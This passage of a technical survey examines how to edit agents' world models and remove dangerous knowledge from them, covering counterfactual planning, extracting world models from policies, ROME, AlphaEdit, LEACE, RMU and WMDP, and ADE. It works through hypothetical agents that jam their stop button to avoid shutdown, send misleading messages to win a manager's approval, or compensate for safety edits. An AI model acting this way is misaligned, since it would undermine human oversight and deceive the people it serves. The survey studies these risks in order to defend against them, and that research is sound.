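Holtman replied that compensation works only if an earlier distortion can cancel the edit and the edit stays fixed. Many edits can't be cancelled this way. One that overwrites the number, as in the last row, ignores whatever the learner puts there. An editing program can also keep adjusting the model until it meets some criterion, which Holtman says fairness researchers have begun to do. In the example, such a program would respond to an output of 0.9 by subtracting 0.8.

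Compensation also requires a feedback loop that pushes the learner towards the right distortion. This loop has to work against the rest of the training, which fits the model to past observations, and a record of real messages and replies contradicts an output of 0.9. But partial compensation can still be enough to bring back the behaviour. If the learner gives equal weight to squared errors before and after the edit, its best output is 0.7. The planner then uses 0.3, expects 3 points from the misleading message and sends it.

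Overwriting can also fail if the learner is rewarded for results after the edit. The learner can't change the 0.1, but it may be able to raise the predicted reward for an approved request from 10 points to 50, and 0.1 × 50 is again 5. An editor who overwrites one number therefore has to check which other outputs could carry the same information.

Holtman's simplest remedy is to use a model-based agent, in which designers can cut the feedback loop. Holtman thinks cutting the loop is harder to guarantee in agents without a separate model, and offers no guarantee if a dedicated attacker manipulates what the agent observes.

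The commenter conceded that if the edit erases the information in a sensible way, the learned model has no incentive to compensate. For example, designers who found the part of a model that detects a customer's gender could hold it at a middle value. The commenter still objected that knowledge in learned models is sometimes spread so widely that it is hard to remove, and that the proof that an edit works would have to come from testing, a kind of proof many regulators and businesses are reluctant to accept. Neither objection is about compensation, and Holtman seems right on that point, provided that nothing trains the model on what happens after the edit.

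### Which agents meet that condition

MuZero does not keep the model separate from the planner, because its three functions train together. Training rolls the dynamics function forward several steps and compares the predicted reward, value and policy with the rewards from the game, the later results and the moves the search favored. The errors flow back through the prediction function into the dynamics function. If designers inserted a subtraction between the two functions and went on training, they would be in the second row of the table. If they changed the dynamics function's weights directly, the same errors would push the weights back. They would have to make the edit after training, when the policy and value estimates already reflect the original model.

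Dreamer comes much closer to meeting Holtman's requirement, because its world model stays fixed while the actor and critic are trained in it. A language model that serves only as a simulator for a separate agent, like one version of Qwen-AgentWorld, meets the requirement if its training ends before the edit.

Some robotics research is moving away from keeping the model and planner separate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes "world-action models", which jointly predict what the robot will observe and what it should do. It says that these models and recent work on video generation have blurred the boundary between predicting and acting. If one network produces both outputs from the same internal activity, falsifying the predicted video might not change the predicted action.

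Agents that learn only a policy have no separate world model to edit. Holtman still counts them as having a limited world model, because they encode how the world turns actions into reward. But the policy may output only the best next action, not a score for each alternative, which leaves an editor no scores to change. Holtman suggests that designers instead leave fines out of the reward function, so the agent behaves as if the regulator imposed no fines. This method doesn't require a separate model, but it doesn't cover side effects of the regulator's work, such as customers leaving after they read about an investigation. Holtman accepts some of this leakage because markets can tolerate some gaming.

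An agent can even plan from a world model without ever storing one. A program could start with a rough plan, repeatedly draw random candidate models, score each by how well it fits past observations, and adjust the plan towards what works in the best-fitting candidates. Given enough time, it should reach much the same plan as an agent that first settles on a model. An editor who searched the program's memory for its beliefs about the manager would find nothing to change. This method takes more computation than the usual arrangement, so engineers have some reason to keep the model and planner separate. Editors who knew the code could still intervene by overwriting the chosen probability in each candidate after the program has scored it.

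The planner can also affect the model through the data the agent collects. Chu and colleagues point out that an agent's own experience makes its model more accurate in the situations that matter for its decisions. This leaves the edit intact if the new data train only the original model. Chu and colleagues also describe agents that revise their own models when predictions repeatedly fail. A planning model with a deliberate error will repeatedly make wrong predictions, so such an agent would treat the edit as a fault and repair it, unless its designers make it check the original model instead.

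### Plans that outlast the edit

Even when nothing trains the model through the planner, other networks can retain old plans. Suppose the warehouse robot, which expects 8 points from moving boxes and 9 if it jams its stop button first, has a value network that learned from the accurate model. The network estimates that the robot will earn another 9 points after an hour spent jamming the button, and another 7 after an hour spent moving boxes.

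The designers now edit the model so that jamming has no effect on whether the robot stops. But the planner simulates only the first hour and uses the old value network to estimate the reward for the rest of the day. Adding the two, it scores jamming at 0 + 9 = 9 and moving boxes at 1 + 7 = 8, so it jams the button. The edit doesn't change these scores because it affects a prediction about midday, and the planner's rollout ends long before then. If the designers train a new value network in the edited model, it gives both situations a value of 7. The planner then scores moving boxes at 8 and jamming at 7, so it moves boxes.

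A policy network can store the behavior more directly, with "jam the button" as its response to arriving at work. Training the old policy further inside the edited model may remove this response, because jamming now scores worse there. But this only works for situations that the rollouts reach, so it corrects little in situations that the policy already avoids.

A sound edit therefore requires a particular order of operations:

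1. Train the world model only to predict, and measure its errors before any edit.
2. Edit a copy of it. Overwrite predictions instead of shifting them, and check whether other outputs carry the same information.
3. Train new policy and value networks inside the edited copy. They must not start from networks that learned from the original model, or from recordings of the unwanted behaviour.
4. When new data arrive, update the original model, edit a fresh copy and bring the policy and value networks up to date in that copy.

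The third step takes the most work, because designers who discover a new danger have to repeat much of the agent's training. Holtman's counterfactual planners avoid this retraining by computing their actions afresh at every time step. But they are mathematical designs, and practical agents store values and policies because a full search takes too long.

### How to compute a world model from a policy

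An old policy can expose more dangerous knowledge than a few stored habits. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who can query a sufficiently general policy can compute an approximate world model from its outputs, even if the agent never had an explicit model.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the loading bay and then pressing a switch, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible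 agent.

The questioner extracts a probability by offering the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met. For the office agent, both goals involve sending the misleading message ten times, but one is to get at most r approvals and the other is to get more than r. The two goals begin with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which goal it rates as easier, without anyone having to send a message.

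When r is 0, a competent agent tries for more than r approvals. As r rises, it switches to trying for at most r when r reaches the median number of approvals. If the true probability is 0.5, the chance of at most four approvals is 38% and the chance of at most five is 62%, so the agent switches at r = 5. The estimated probability is (r + 0.5)/11, which gives 0.5. Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields the whole transition function.

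Real agents make mistakes, which blurs the switching point. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value at a depth of 101. Getting within 0.01 takes a depth of about 10,000. A long horizon can therefore make the estimate from a poor agent as accurate as the estimate from a good agent with a short horizon.

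### What the theorem means for an edited agent

Suppose the designers train a general policy in an accurate model, then edit the model so that the misleading message works with probability 0.1, but leave the policy unchanged. The policy still switches at r = 5, so the deleted probability, 0.5, can be recovered from it. The edit removed the knowledge from the model but not from the policy, so that knowledge still affects the agent's behavior if the policy chooses its actions or suggests moves to a search.

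If designers fully retrain the policy in the edited copy, the policy switches at r = 1 and the estimate falls to 0.14. Richens and colleagues show that the method recovers an agent's own model of the world, right or wrong, as long as the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to that model. Designers could therefore use the method to check whether an edit has reached the policy. Nobody appears to have tried this on an edited agent.

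The retrained agent also does badly at some goals. Given a choice between getting at most two approvals in ten and getting more than two, it chooses the first goal because its model predicts a 93% chance of success. The actual chance is about 5%, and the other goal would have succeeded 95% of the time. An agent that lacks a piece of knowledge can't do well at every goal that depends on it, which is the intended result when the knowledge is how to mislead managers.

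Richens and colleagues see extraction as useful for safety. Several safety proposals need an accurate world model to check an agent's plans, and people may be unable to build one for a domain that only the agent has mastered. A model extracted from the agent becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. But the same result means it is harder to guarantee that an agent lacks dangerous knowledge, because a policy learns about the world just by becoming good at many tasks.

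The theorem has gaps that matter to an editor. The bound is too loose to be useful for rare events. At a depth of 101, with the same failure rate, the estimate of a true probability of 0.01 can be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself. A policy may therefore contain no usable estimate of an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent, even an optimal one. Finally, the theorem only establishes what information the policy contains, so it doesn't show that the agent uses its implicit model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally at all.

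Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on longer records of random behaviour to make them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. However, this world is tiny compared with an office or a website, and the method needs separate questions for each transition.

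### How much of the model a policy holds

The theorem's original proof covers only deterministic agents that observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions for agents with a failure rate below one half. In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

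Cifuentes also found much simpler questions for agents that don't act at random. Each question offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, because 0.7³ is about 0.34. It prefers one success to four failures in a row, because 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. These two answers are enough to show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

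But real agents handle some transitions better than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that no suboptimal agent that looks only at the current state can keep its failure rate below a fixed level on goals of every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If a transition's true probability is 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on such goals at a depth of 10, the estimate implied by its behaviour is within 0.09 of the truth, compared with 0.25 under the bound of Richens and colleagues. *World Models in Pieces* also shows that, for transitions the agent handles badly, any model built from its behaviour must differ from the real world by some minimum amount.

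This piecemeal view suits the editor's problem better, because the designers need to know only whether a policy contains the part of a world model about the stop button, not a complete model. A test for that part could succeed or fail regardless of what the agent knows about boxes. But the test requires the true probability as an input, which designers would have for a stop button but perhaps not for a step in making a pathogen.

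An agent with a single goal holds far less information about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much the best policy for one reward function reveals about a world. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. If nothing is known about the world beforehand, each policy is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one it is conveys n log₂ m bits. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the world needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

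So nobody could use a policy that only books travel to reconstruct the virology in an accurate world model. This is a reason to prefer narrow agents, and it suggests that an old policy matters less when it has learned only one task. But a harmful habit takes very little information to store. The instruction to jam the button in one state takes only 2.3 of the 46 bits, and the robot can follow it even if it contains no prediction of what the button does.

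### Planning inside a policy network

Researchers can also look for world models in a network's internal activity. They typically train a *probe*, a small program that reads a feature, such as the position of a game's pieces, from that activity. They then alter the activity to represent a different position and check whether the agent moves as if the pieces had changed places. Richens and colleagues cite such work as growing evidence that agents trained without a model learn one anyway. They also cite Bush and colleagues (2025), among others, for signs that such agents may plan.

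They also point out two weaknesses in the method. Researchers usually have to supply examples of the feature they are looking for, so some of the knowledge may be in the probe instead of the agent. And a network that represents the current position may not predict the result of each action, and a planner needs those predictions.

If policy networks learn to plan internally, the order of operations above becomes more important. An agent could have an explicit world model that designers have edited and a policy network that runs its own search over an older, accurate model. Retraining the network from scratch in the edited model would solve this problem, because the network would learn only from that model. Editing the network directly would require finding the dangerous knowledge in its weights.

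## How facts and concepts are removed from neural networks

Three families of methods can change what a trained network knows, whether it is a world model or a policy that has learned one. *Knowledge editing* changes the network's weights so that it acts as if a chosen fact were different. *Concept erasure* changes the network's internal representation so that a chosen concept cannot be recovered from it. *Unlearning* usually aims to remove knowledge of a whole subject, such as virology. Researchers have developed and tested all three almost entirely on language models, with only a few attempts on models that predict the results of actions.

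### Changing one fact with ROME

Editing a fact is easier if we know where the network recalls it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for this place in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's name, which often stopped the model from giving the right answer. Then they restored the original *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, in one place at a time.

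Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention.

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on this finding, treats part of a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. A key, k, is a list of numbers that represents the subject. A value, v, encodes what the model knows about that subject. The layer's weight matrix, M, turns one into the other, so Mk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

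1. It records the layer's activations at the end of the words "Space Needle" in about 50 short random contexts and averages them. This gives the key, k\*.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the network answer "Paris" but leaves its completions of "Space Needle is a" much as they were.
3. It changes the matrix so that k\* now returns v\*.

The new matrix is

M + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Mk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

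The term v\* − Mk\* is the desired value minus the layer's current output. C summarises the keys the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse steers the change towards directions that are rare among other keys. The change is a rank-one update, meaning the product of one column and one row of numbers.

ROME installed the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test, but it edits one fact at a time and in only one direction. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome therefore still doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If they are right, a successful edit in one layer doesn't show that the old fact was stored only in that layer.

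### Protecting other facts with AlphaEdit

An invented example shows how an edit can damage other facts. Suppose keys have three numbers, values have one, and M = (2, 5, 0). The layer stores two facts that the editor wants to keep, with keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and values 2 and 5. The fact to change has the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its value is currently 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the editor wants to change it to 10.

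The smallest change to M that achieves this adds (5.28, 0, 7.04), but it also raises the value of the first fact from 2 to 7.28. ROME's use of C would reduce this damage but not eliminate it. Adding (0, 0, 11) instead raises the edited fact's value by 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, to the required 10, and leaves the values of the other two facts unchanged.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply this idea to real networks. They collect the keys of the facts to preserve in a matrix, K₀, and compute a second matrix, N, that keeps only the directions that none of those keys uses. These directions form the *null space*. Whatever change Δ the editor wants, AlphaEdit applies ΔN instead. Since NK₀ = 0,

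(M + ΔN)K₀ = MK₀

and every preserved key returns the same value as before.

In practice, the guarantee is only approximate. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so editors usually estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if the preserved keys use it very little. The method also cannot edit a dangerous fact whose key consists entirely of directions that the preserved facts use. If the key in the example were (0.6, 0.8, 0), no permitted change could alter its value.

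Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The edited model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 64.4% for ROME. But its score on similar facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main figures and then tested it with more edits. After 5,000 edits, Llama 3 preferred the new answer only 49% of the time. GPT-J, an older model, also dropped to 48% but recovered to 98% after 10,000 edits, and they could not say whether this recovery was real. The method failed almost completely on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which they suspect is due to the design of these networks. Gemma 2, for instance, rescales the output of its feed-forward layers, which breaks the assumption that a change to the weights changes the output proportionally.

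Editing can also affect whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. Llama 3's score on a test of both dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, so removing dangerous facts one by one could weaken a model's refusals.

### Whether an edit reaches related facts

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that depend on it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

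*SUIT* (2025) reports AlphaEdit's results on 100 single edits of this kind. The edits always carried over to other names for the same person. They carried over to facts like the sibling's profession 48% of the time and to other logical consequences 21% of the time. They never carried over when a question identified the person indirectly, as the founder of a record label.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, an edit updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should not. AlphaEdit updated 66.8% and disturbed 71.2%, despite its guarantee. This is probably because a key mostly identifies its subject, so other facts about the same subject have nearly the same key. Consistent with this, Huang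 and colleagues found more damage where the keys to be preserved were closer to the edited key. Their method plans the new values of neighbouring facts together and abandons an edit if the plan doesn't produce the intended answers. It improved both measures by at least 7%, but many errors remain.

Both kinds of error would matter in a world model. If an edit about jamming the stop button doesn't spread to similar actions, the warehouse robot can still block the button with a forklift. If the edit also disturbs neighbouring predictions, the robot may misjudge what happens when it leaves boxes in front of a fire exit.

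### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

Knowledge editing requires a list of facts. Designers also want to hide some general properties, such as whether a manager is tired, which can affect a model's activations in every situation involving a manager. Concept erasure removes such a property from the activations.

The best understood version protects against *linear classifiers*, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. *LEACE* (2023) gives the edit as a formula:

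r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- x is the list of activations for one input, and r(x) is the edited list.
- μ is the average of x over a dataset.
- W is a *whitening* matrix, which mixes and rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount.
- P keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations are correlated with the concept, z.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

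The formula subtracts the part of x that is correlated with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, that part lies along a single direction.

By a theorem, no linear classifier can predict a concept with lower average error than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. This holds for any convex measure of error, such as squared error. For example, suppose the average activations are the same for tired and rested managers. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activations, so it gives both groups the same average output. LEACE makes the averages equal and, among all linear edits that do so, changes the activations least.

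The first tests used short biographies and BERT, an early language model. After LEACE removed information about gender, a linear classifier could predict each person's gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

An editor hides a concept from a whole network by applying the formula to each layer in turn, because each edit changes the next layer's input. Removing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) this way from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The large increase suggests that the model relies heavily on parts of speech, so even a precise edit harms its predictions when the concept is useful.

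### What linear erasure misses

The theorem does not cover classifiers that combine activations in other ways. Suppose a world model represents the time of day as a and a manager's habits as b, with no other information about tiredness. Early risers are tired in the evening and late risers are tired in the morning.

| Time of day, a | Manager, b | Tired, z = a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Evening (+1) | Early riser (+1) | Yes (+1) |
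| Morning (−1) | Late riser (−1) | Yes (+1) |
| Evening (+1) | Late riser (−1) | No (−1) |
| Morning (−1) | Early riser (+1) | No (−1) |

If the four cases are equally common, a and b are independent, and both average 0 among tired managers and among rested ones. There is therefore no correlation for LEACE to remove, and r(x) = x. Yet multiplying a by b always reveals whether a manager is tired. A policy or value network is not linear, so it can easily learn to compute this product.

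*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank members of two groups after erasure has made the groups' averages equal. Suppose an activation is 1 for three out of every four tired managers, −3 for the other, and 0 for every rested manager. Both groups average 0, but an agent that compares one tired and one rested manager and picks the one with the higher activation will pick the tired one three times in four. Planners rank options, so this remaining information could matter more for them than for an ordinary classifier.

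*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every possible classifier from detecting a concept without damaging other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like an encrypted message.

Under some conditions, later methods come closer to removing a concept completely. Some first compute fixed nonlinear functions of the activations, such as products, and then erase the concept linearly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only classifiers that are linear in those functions from recovering the concept. Their method, Obliviator, instead reduces a general measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the concept in many small steps.

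In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. An encoder turns the activations into an edited version, and a decoder rebuilds the originals from the edited version and the true value of the concept. The training penalises rebuilding errors and any dependence between the edited version and the concept. If the decoder rebuilds the originals perfectly and no dependence remains, the edited version provably keeps as much information about them as possible without revealing the concept, though real training only approaches these conditions.

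In the example of the tired manager, the encoder could keep the time of day and drop the manager's habits. Tiredness can't be inferred from the time alone, and the decoder can recover the habits by multiplying a by z. The planner then has no information about who is an early riser. The encoder could instead keep the habits and drop the time of day, but it can't keep both.

The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. In the earlier example of the doubtful request, managers are usually tired in the evening, so no encoder can keep the exact hour while fully hiding tiredness.

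Simai and colleagues could still predict professions from BERT's activations with about 74% accuracy after hiding gender almost completely from nonlinear classifiers. Two versions of Obliviator gave accuracies of about 56% and 61% at the same level of protection.

Their decoder also lets designers choose what replaces the truth. If designers always enter "rested", the decoder produces the activations the model would have had for a rested manager, which is close to what Holtman wants from a deliberately false model. The researchers tested this kind of substitution on Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model, by entering "non-toxic" for every state. The toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and the text became slightly less fluent and relevant.

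### Scrambling a whole subject with RMU

Unlearning methods try to remove a subject such as virology by working from a collection of texts about it, because the subject is too broad to edit fact by fact and isn't a single property that an encoder could hide. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure how well these methods work. The first version of the test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), had 4,157 questions with four choices each, so guessing scores 25%.

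Publishing questions about building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the public questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous steps, resembles them or forms one part of them. Li and colleagues checked this substitute against 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on the public questions as on the private ones before unlearning, and the two scores were also close after it. EleutherAI found that the public questions are partly guessable from the length of the answers.

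The same project produced the unlearning method now called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU trains the model to minimise

‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

averaged over many texts. Here x_f is a hazardous passage and x_r a harmless one. The model's activations at a chosen layer are h, and h₀ is the same layer in an untouched copy of the original model. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets how far to push along it. The first term drags the activations for hazardous text towards one meaningless point. The second holds those for harmless text where they were, and α sets its weight. The push has to be strong enough, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) proposes setting it in proportion to the size of the original activations.

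*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes how RMU affects a model's later layers. Suppose the model should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU moves the activations for the passages about each parent to the same point, the later layers get the same input for both, so the model has to answer questions about either parent's job the same way.

In a world model, the same process would give every plan that involves the scrambled subject the same predicted reward. As with a deleted GRAM module, the editor can't choose that reward. If it happens to be 12, and the best harmless plan scores 10, the planner picks one of the plans involving the scrambled subject at random. ROME and the decoder of Simai and colleagues do let the editor choose the new prediction.

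An early version of the method, whose scores are now out of date, pushed activations from an "expert" direction towards a "novice" one. It cut the accuracy of the language model Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its basic knowledge of virology and computer security.

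By 2026, many methods could reduce a model's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to near chance, and researchers had turned to the damage done to closely related harmless knowledge. *RA²* (2026) introduces a method designed to preserve this harmless knowledge and compares it with others on Zephyr-7B. One of these, NPO, works on the model's output by making the hazardous text less probable.

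| Method | WMDP (lower is better) | MMLU | Harmless neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, with a penalty for other changes | 52.8% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| RMU | 27.0% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| KUDA | 28.2% | 55.3% | 22.7% |
| RA² | 29.4% | 56.6% | 41.8% |

RMU barely lowered the model's MMLU score, but it destroyed most of what the model knew about neighbouring topics (last column). RA² kept more of this knowledge, though still much less than NPO, which removed little of the hazardous knowledge.

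Another recent method borrows AlphaEdit's idea of allowing only changes that leave preserved knowledge alone. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that the method cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.6% to 27.3%, while accuracy on MMLU questions in related subjects fell only from 64.9% to 63.9%. This is the best balance of the three 2026 comparisons, but the method trains the model to give prepared safe answers to hazardous prompts, so it may teach the model to answer differently without removing what it knows. In the same comparison, RMU reduced MMLU accuracy to 23.0%, no better than guessing, whereas the *RA²* table lists it at 56.4%. RMU's results evidently depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

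Making unlearning last can also reduce a model's general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compares four methods tuned to the same near-chance score on WMDP. Three scored between 53.5% and 54.2% on MMLU, while the fourth, built to resist relearning, scored 41.4%.

### Not said, not readable or not there

Researchers use "removed" for three different results. The weakest is that the model no longer mentions a subject. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) train for this in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They list up to 50 terms connected with the person or thing to forget, and the model earns a reward of 1 for an answer that contains none of them and 0 otherwise. The trained model kept 98% of its usefulness but reached only 11% on a measure of how well it had forgotten. A model could also earn the full reward by describing the subject in words that aren't on the list.

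A stronger result is that no linear classifier can recover the knowledge from the activations. LEACE guarantees this for the data used to fit it. RMU does not guarantee it, but Li and colleagues trained linear probes on models treated with an early version of RMU, and the probes found the correct answers only slightly more often than chance. A network that combines the activations nonlinearly may still be able to recover the knowledge, as the product of a and b shows.

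The strongest form of removal leaves none of the knowledge in the weights. Zaradoukas and colleagues give the usual formal definition, called exact unlearning: the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. Data filtering meets this standard by definition, and GRAM is designed to match it at lower cost. Directly checking whether a large model already trained on the data meets the standard would require training it again from scratch, so researchers use relearning tests instead. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model treated with RMU regained 28 percentage points after retraining.

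How strong the removal must be depends on how the planner uses the world model. An agent that receives only written predictions from a separate simulator can't use knowledge that never affects those predictions, so the weakest kind of removal could be enough. A list of forbidden words would not achieve this, because a prediction such as "the manager approves the request" can reveal dangerous knowledge without containing a suspicious word. Dreamer's actor takes the model's internal state as input to a nonlinear network, so hiding a concept from linear classifiers would not reliably hide it from the actor. If the world model keeps learning, or someone steals and retrains it, designers need the knowledge to be gone from the weights.

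## How learned dynamics models have been edited

Few researchers have tried to edit a model that predicts the results of actions. The work closest to the proposals is ADE (Analytical Dynamics Excision), which He and Zhang published in November 2026. ADE edits the world models of Dreamer agents, and the tests include whether a planner does better with the edited model. But He and Zhang removed planted faults and outdated physics from models of simulated walking robots, neither of which is dangerous knowledge as the proposals use the term.

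### How Dreamer's recurrent model works

Dreamer's world model describes the present state with two lists of numbers. In the models that He and Zhang mainly used, based on the first version of Dreamer, the hidden state h has 200 numbers and carries memory from one step to the next. The other list, z, has 30 numbers, contains some randomness and describes the current moment. At each step the network computes

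x = ψ(W[z; a] + b)

h′ = GRU(h, x)

where a is the action, W and b are learned weights, and ψ is a fixed nonlinear function. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that mixes the old memory with the new input, x, to give the new memory, h′.

While the agent acts in the real world, one part of the network computes a new z from h′ and the latest observation. A rollout has no observations, so another part predicts z from h′ alone. Other parts, called output heads, predict the observation and reward from h′ and z.

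The hidden state carries information from one step to the next, which makes deletion harder. If it keeps 90% of its content at each step, a fault that adds 1 to it still contributes about 0.35 ten steps later. Deleting only the faulty step from the data therefore leaves traces of the fault in later steps, so He and Zhang treat every later step as contaminated too, until the memory resets.

Errors also build up, because a rollout feeds each prediction into the next. If every step adds an error of 0.01 and increases the existing error by 5%, the total can reach about 2.1 after 50 steps. An edit that adds little error to one-step predictions can therefore still ruin a longer plan.

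A third difficulty is that some unlearning methods push the unwanted output towards zero. For a walking robot, a predicted velocity of zero means the robot stops abruptly, when it should continue as it would have without the fault.

### Editing with stored sums

ADE involves no retraining. During the original training, the designers store a few totals for each layer that they might later edit: the number of examples, the sum of the layer's inputs and the sum of the products of those inputs. For some output heads they also store totals that involve the correct outputs. To remove some of the data, they run only that data and the contaminated steps after it through the model, compute the same totals and subtract:

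M_r = M_g − M_f

M_g denotes the totals over all the data, M_f the totals over the data to forget, and M_r the totals over the retained data. Suppose a layer has a single input, and the stored count, sum and sum of squares are 1,000, 500 and 1,250. If the data to forget contribute 10, 60 and 360, subtracting them leaves 990, 440 and 890 for the retained data. The retained inputs therefore average about 0.44 and the forgotten ones 6. The designers can calculate this even if they no longer have the retained data.

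ADE uses these totals to make three kinds of change. The first removes the model's response to inputs unlike those in the retained data. ADE finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the retained inputs and shields them from this change, much as AlphaEdit protects preserved facts. In each of the other directions, it removes roughly this share of the layer's response:

forgotten variation / (retained variation + forgotten variation)

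If the forgotten data vary 99 times as much as the retained data in some direction, the layer loses 99% of its response in that direction. ADE also adjusts the layer's constant term so the layer behaves as if the input's value in that direction were its average over the retained data. This avoids the problem with zeros.

Layer W is a good place for this change because information about the current state and action reaches the memory only through it. He and Zhang prove that if the edited layer completely blocks a faulty input and the memory starts clean, the fault cannot affect the memory later.

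Removing outdated physics requires a different kind of edit. A heavy robot passes through many of the same positions and speeds as a light one, so few directions in the hidden state are specific to the heavy robot. ADE finds up to three directions along which the hidden state varies far more on the data to be forgotten than on the data to be retained. It then weakens the recurrent weights, which carry the hidden state from one step to the next, along those directions.

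The last change recalibrates the heads that predict the reward and the next z. For each one, ADE calculates from the stored totals alone which head would have fitted the retained data best. It then moves the actual head towards that one on the forgotten steps and keeps it close to its old output on the retained steps. It gives the two groups equal weight, even though there are far more retained steps.

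Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so ADE edits the input layer first, reruns the data to be forgotten through the edited model, then edits the next layer, and so on. The edited layers hold about 34% of the model's weights.

ADE, unlike GRAM, lets designers choose after training what to remove, if they stored the totals and still have examples of the unwanted material.

### Tests on simulated robots

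He and Zhang used three standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have two legs, and Hopper, which has one. Each world model learned from a million ordinary steps plus one of four kinds of unwanted material:

- a velocity trigger, in which an extreme sensor pattern followed by a particular action reverses the robot's velocity;
- a reward trigger, in which the pattern brings a false reward of 100;
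- 100,000 steps with a tenth of the normal friction;
- 100,000 steps with twice the normal body mass.

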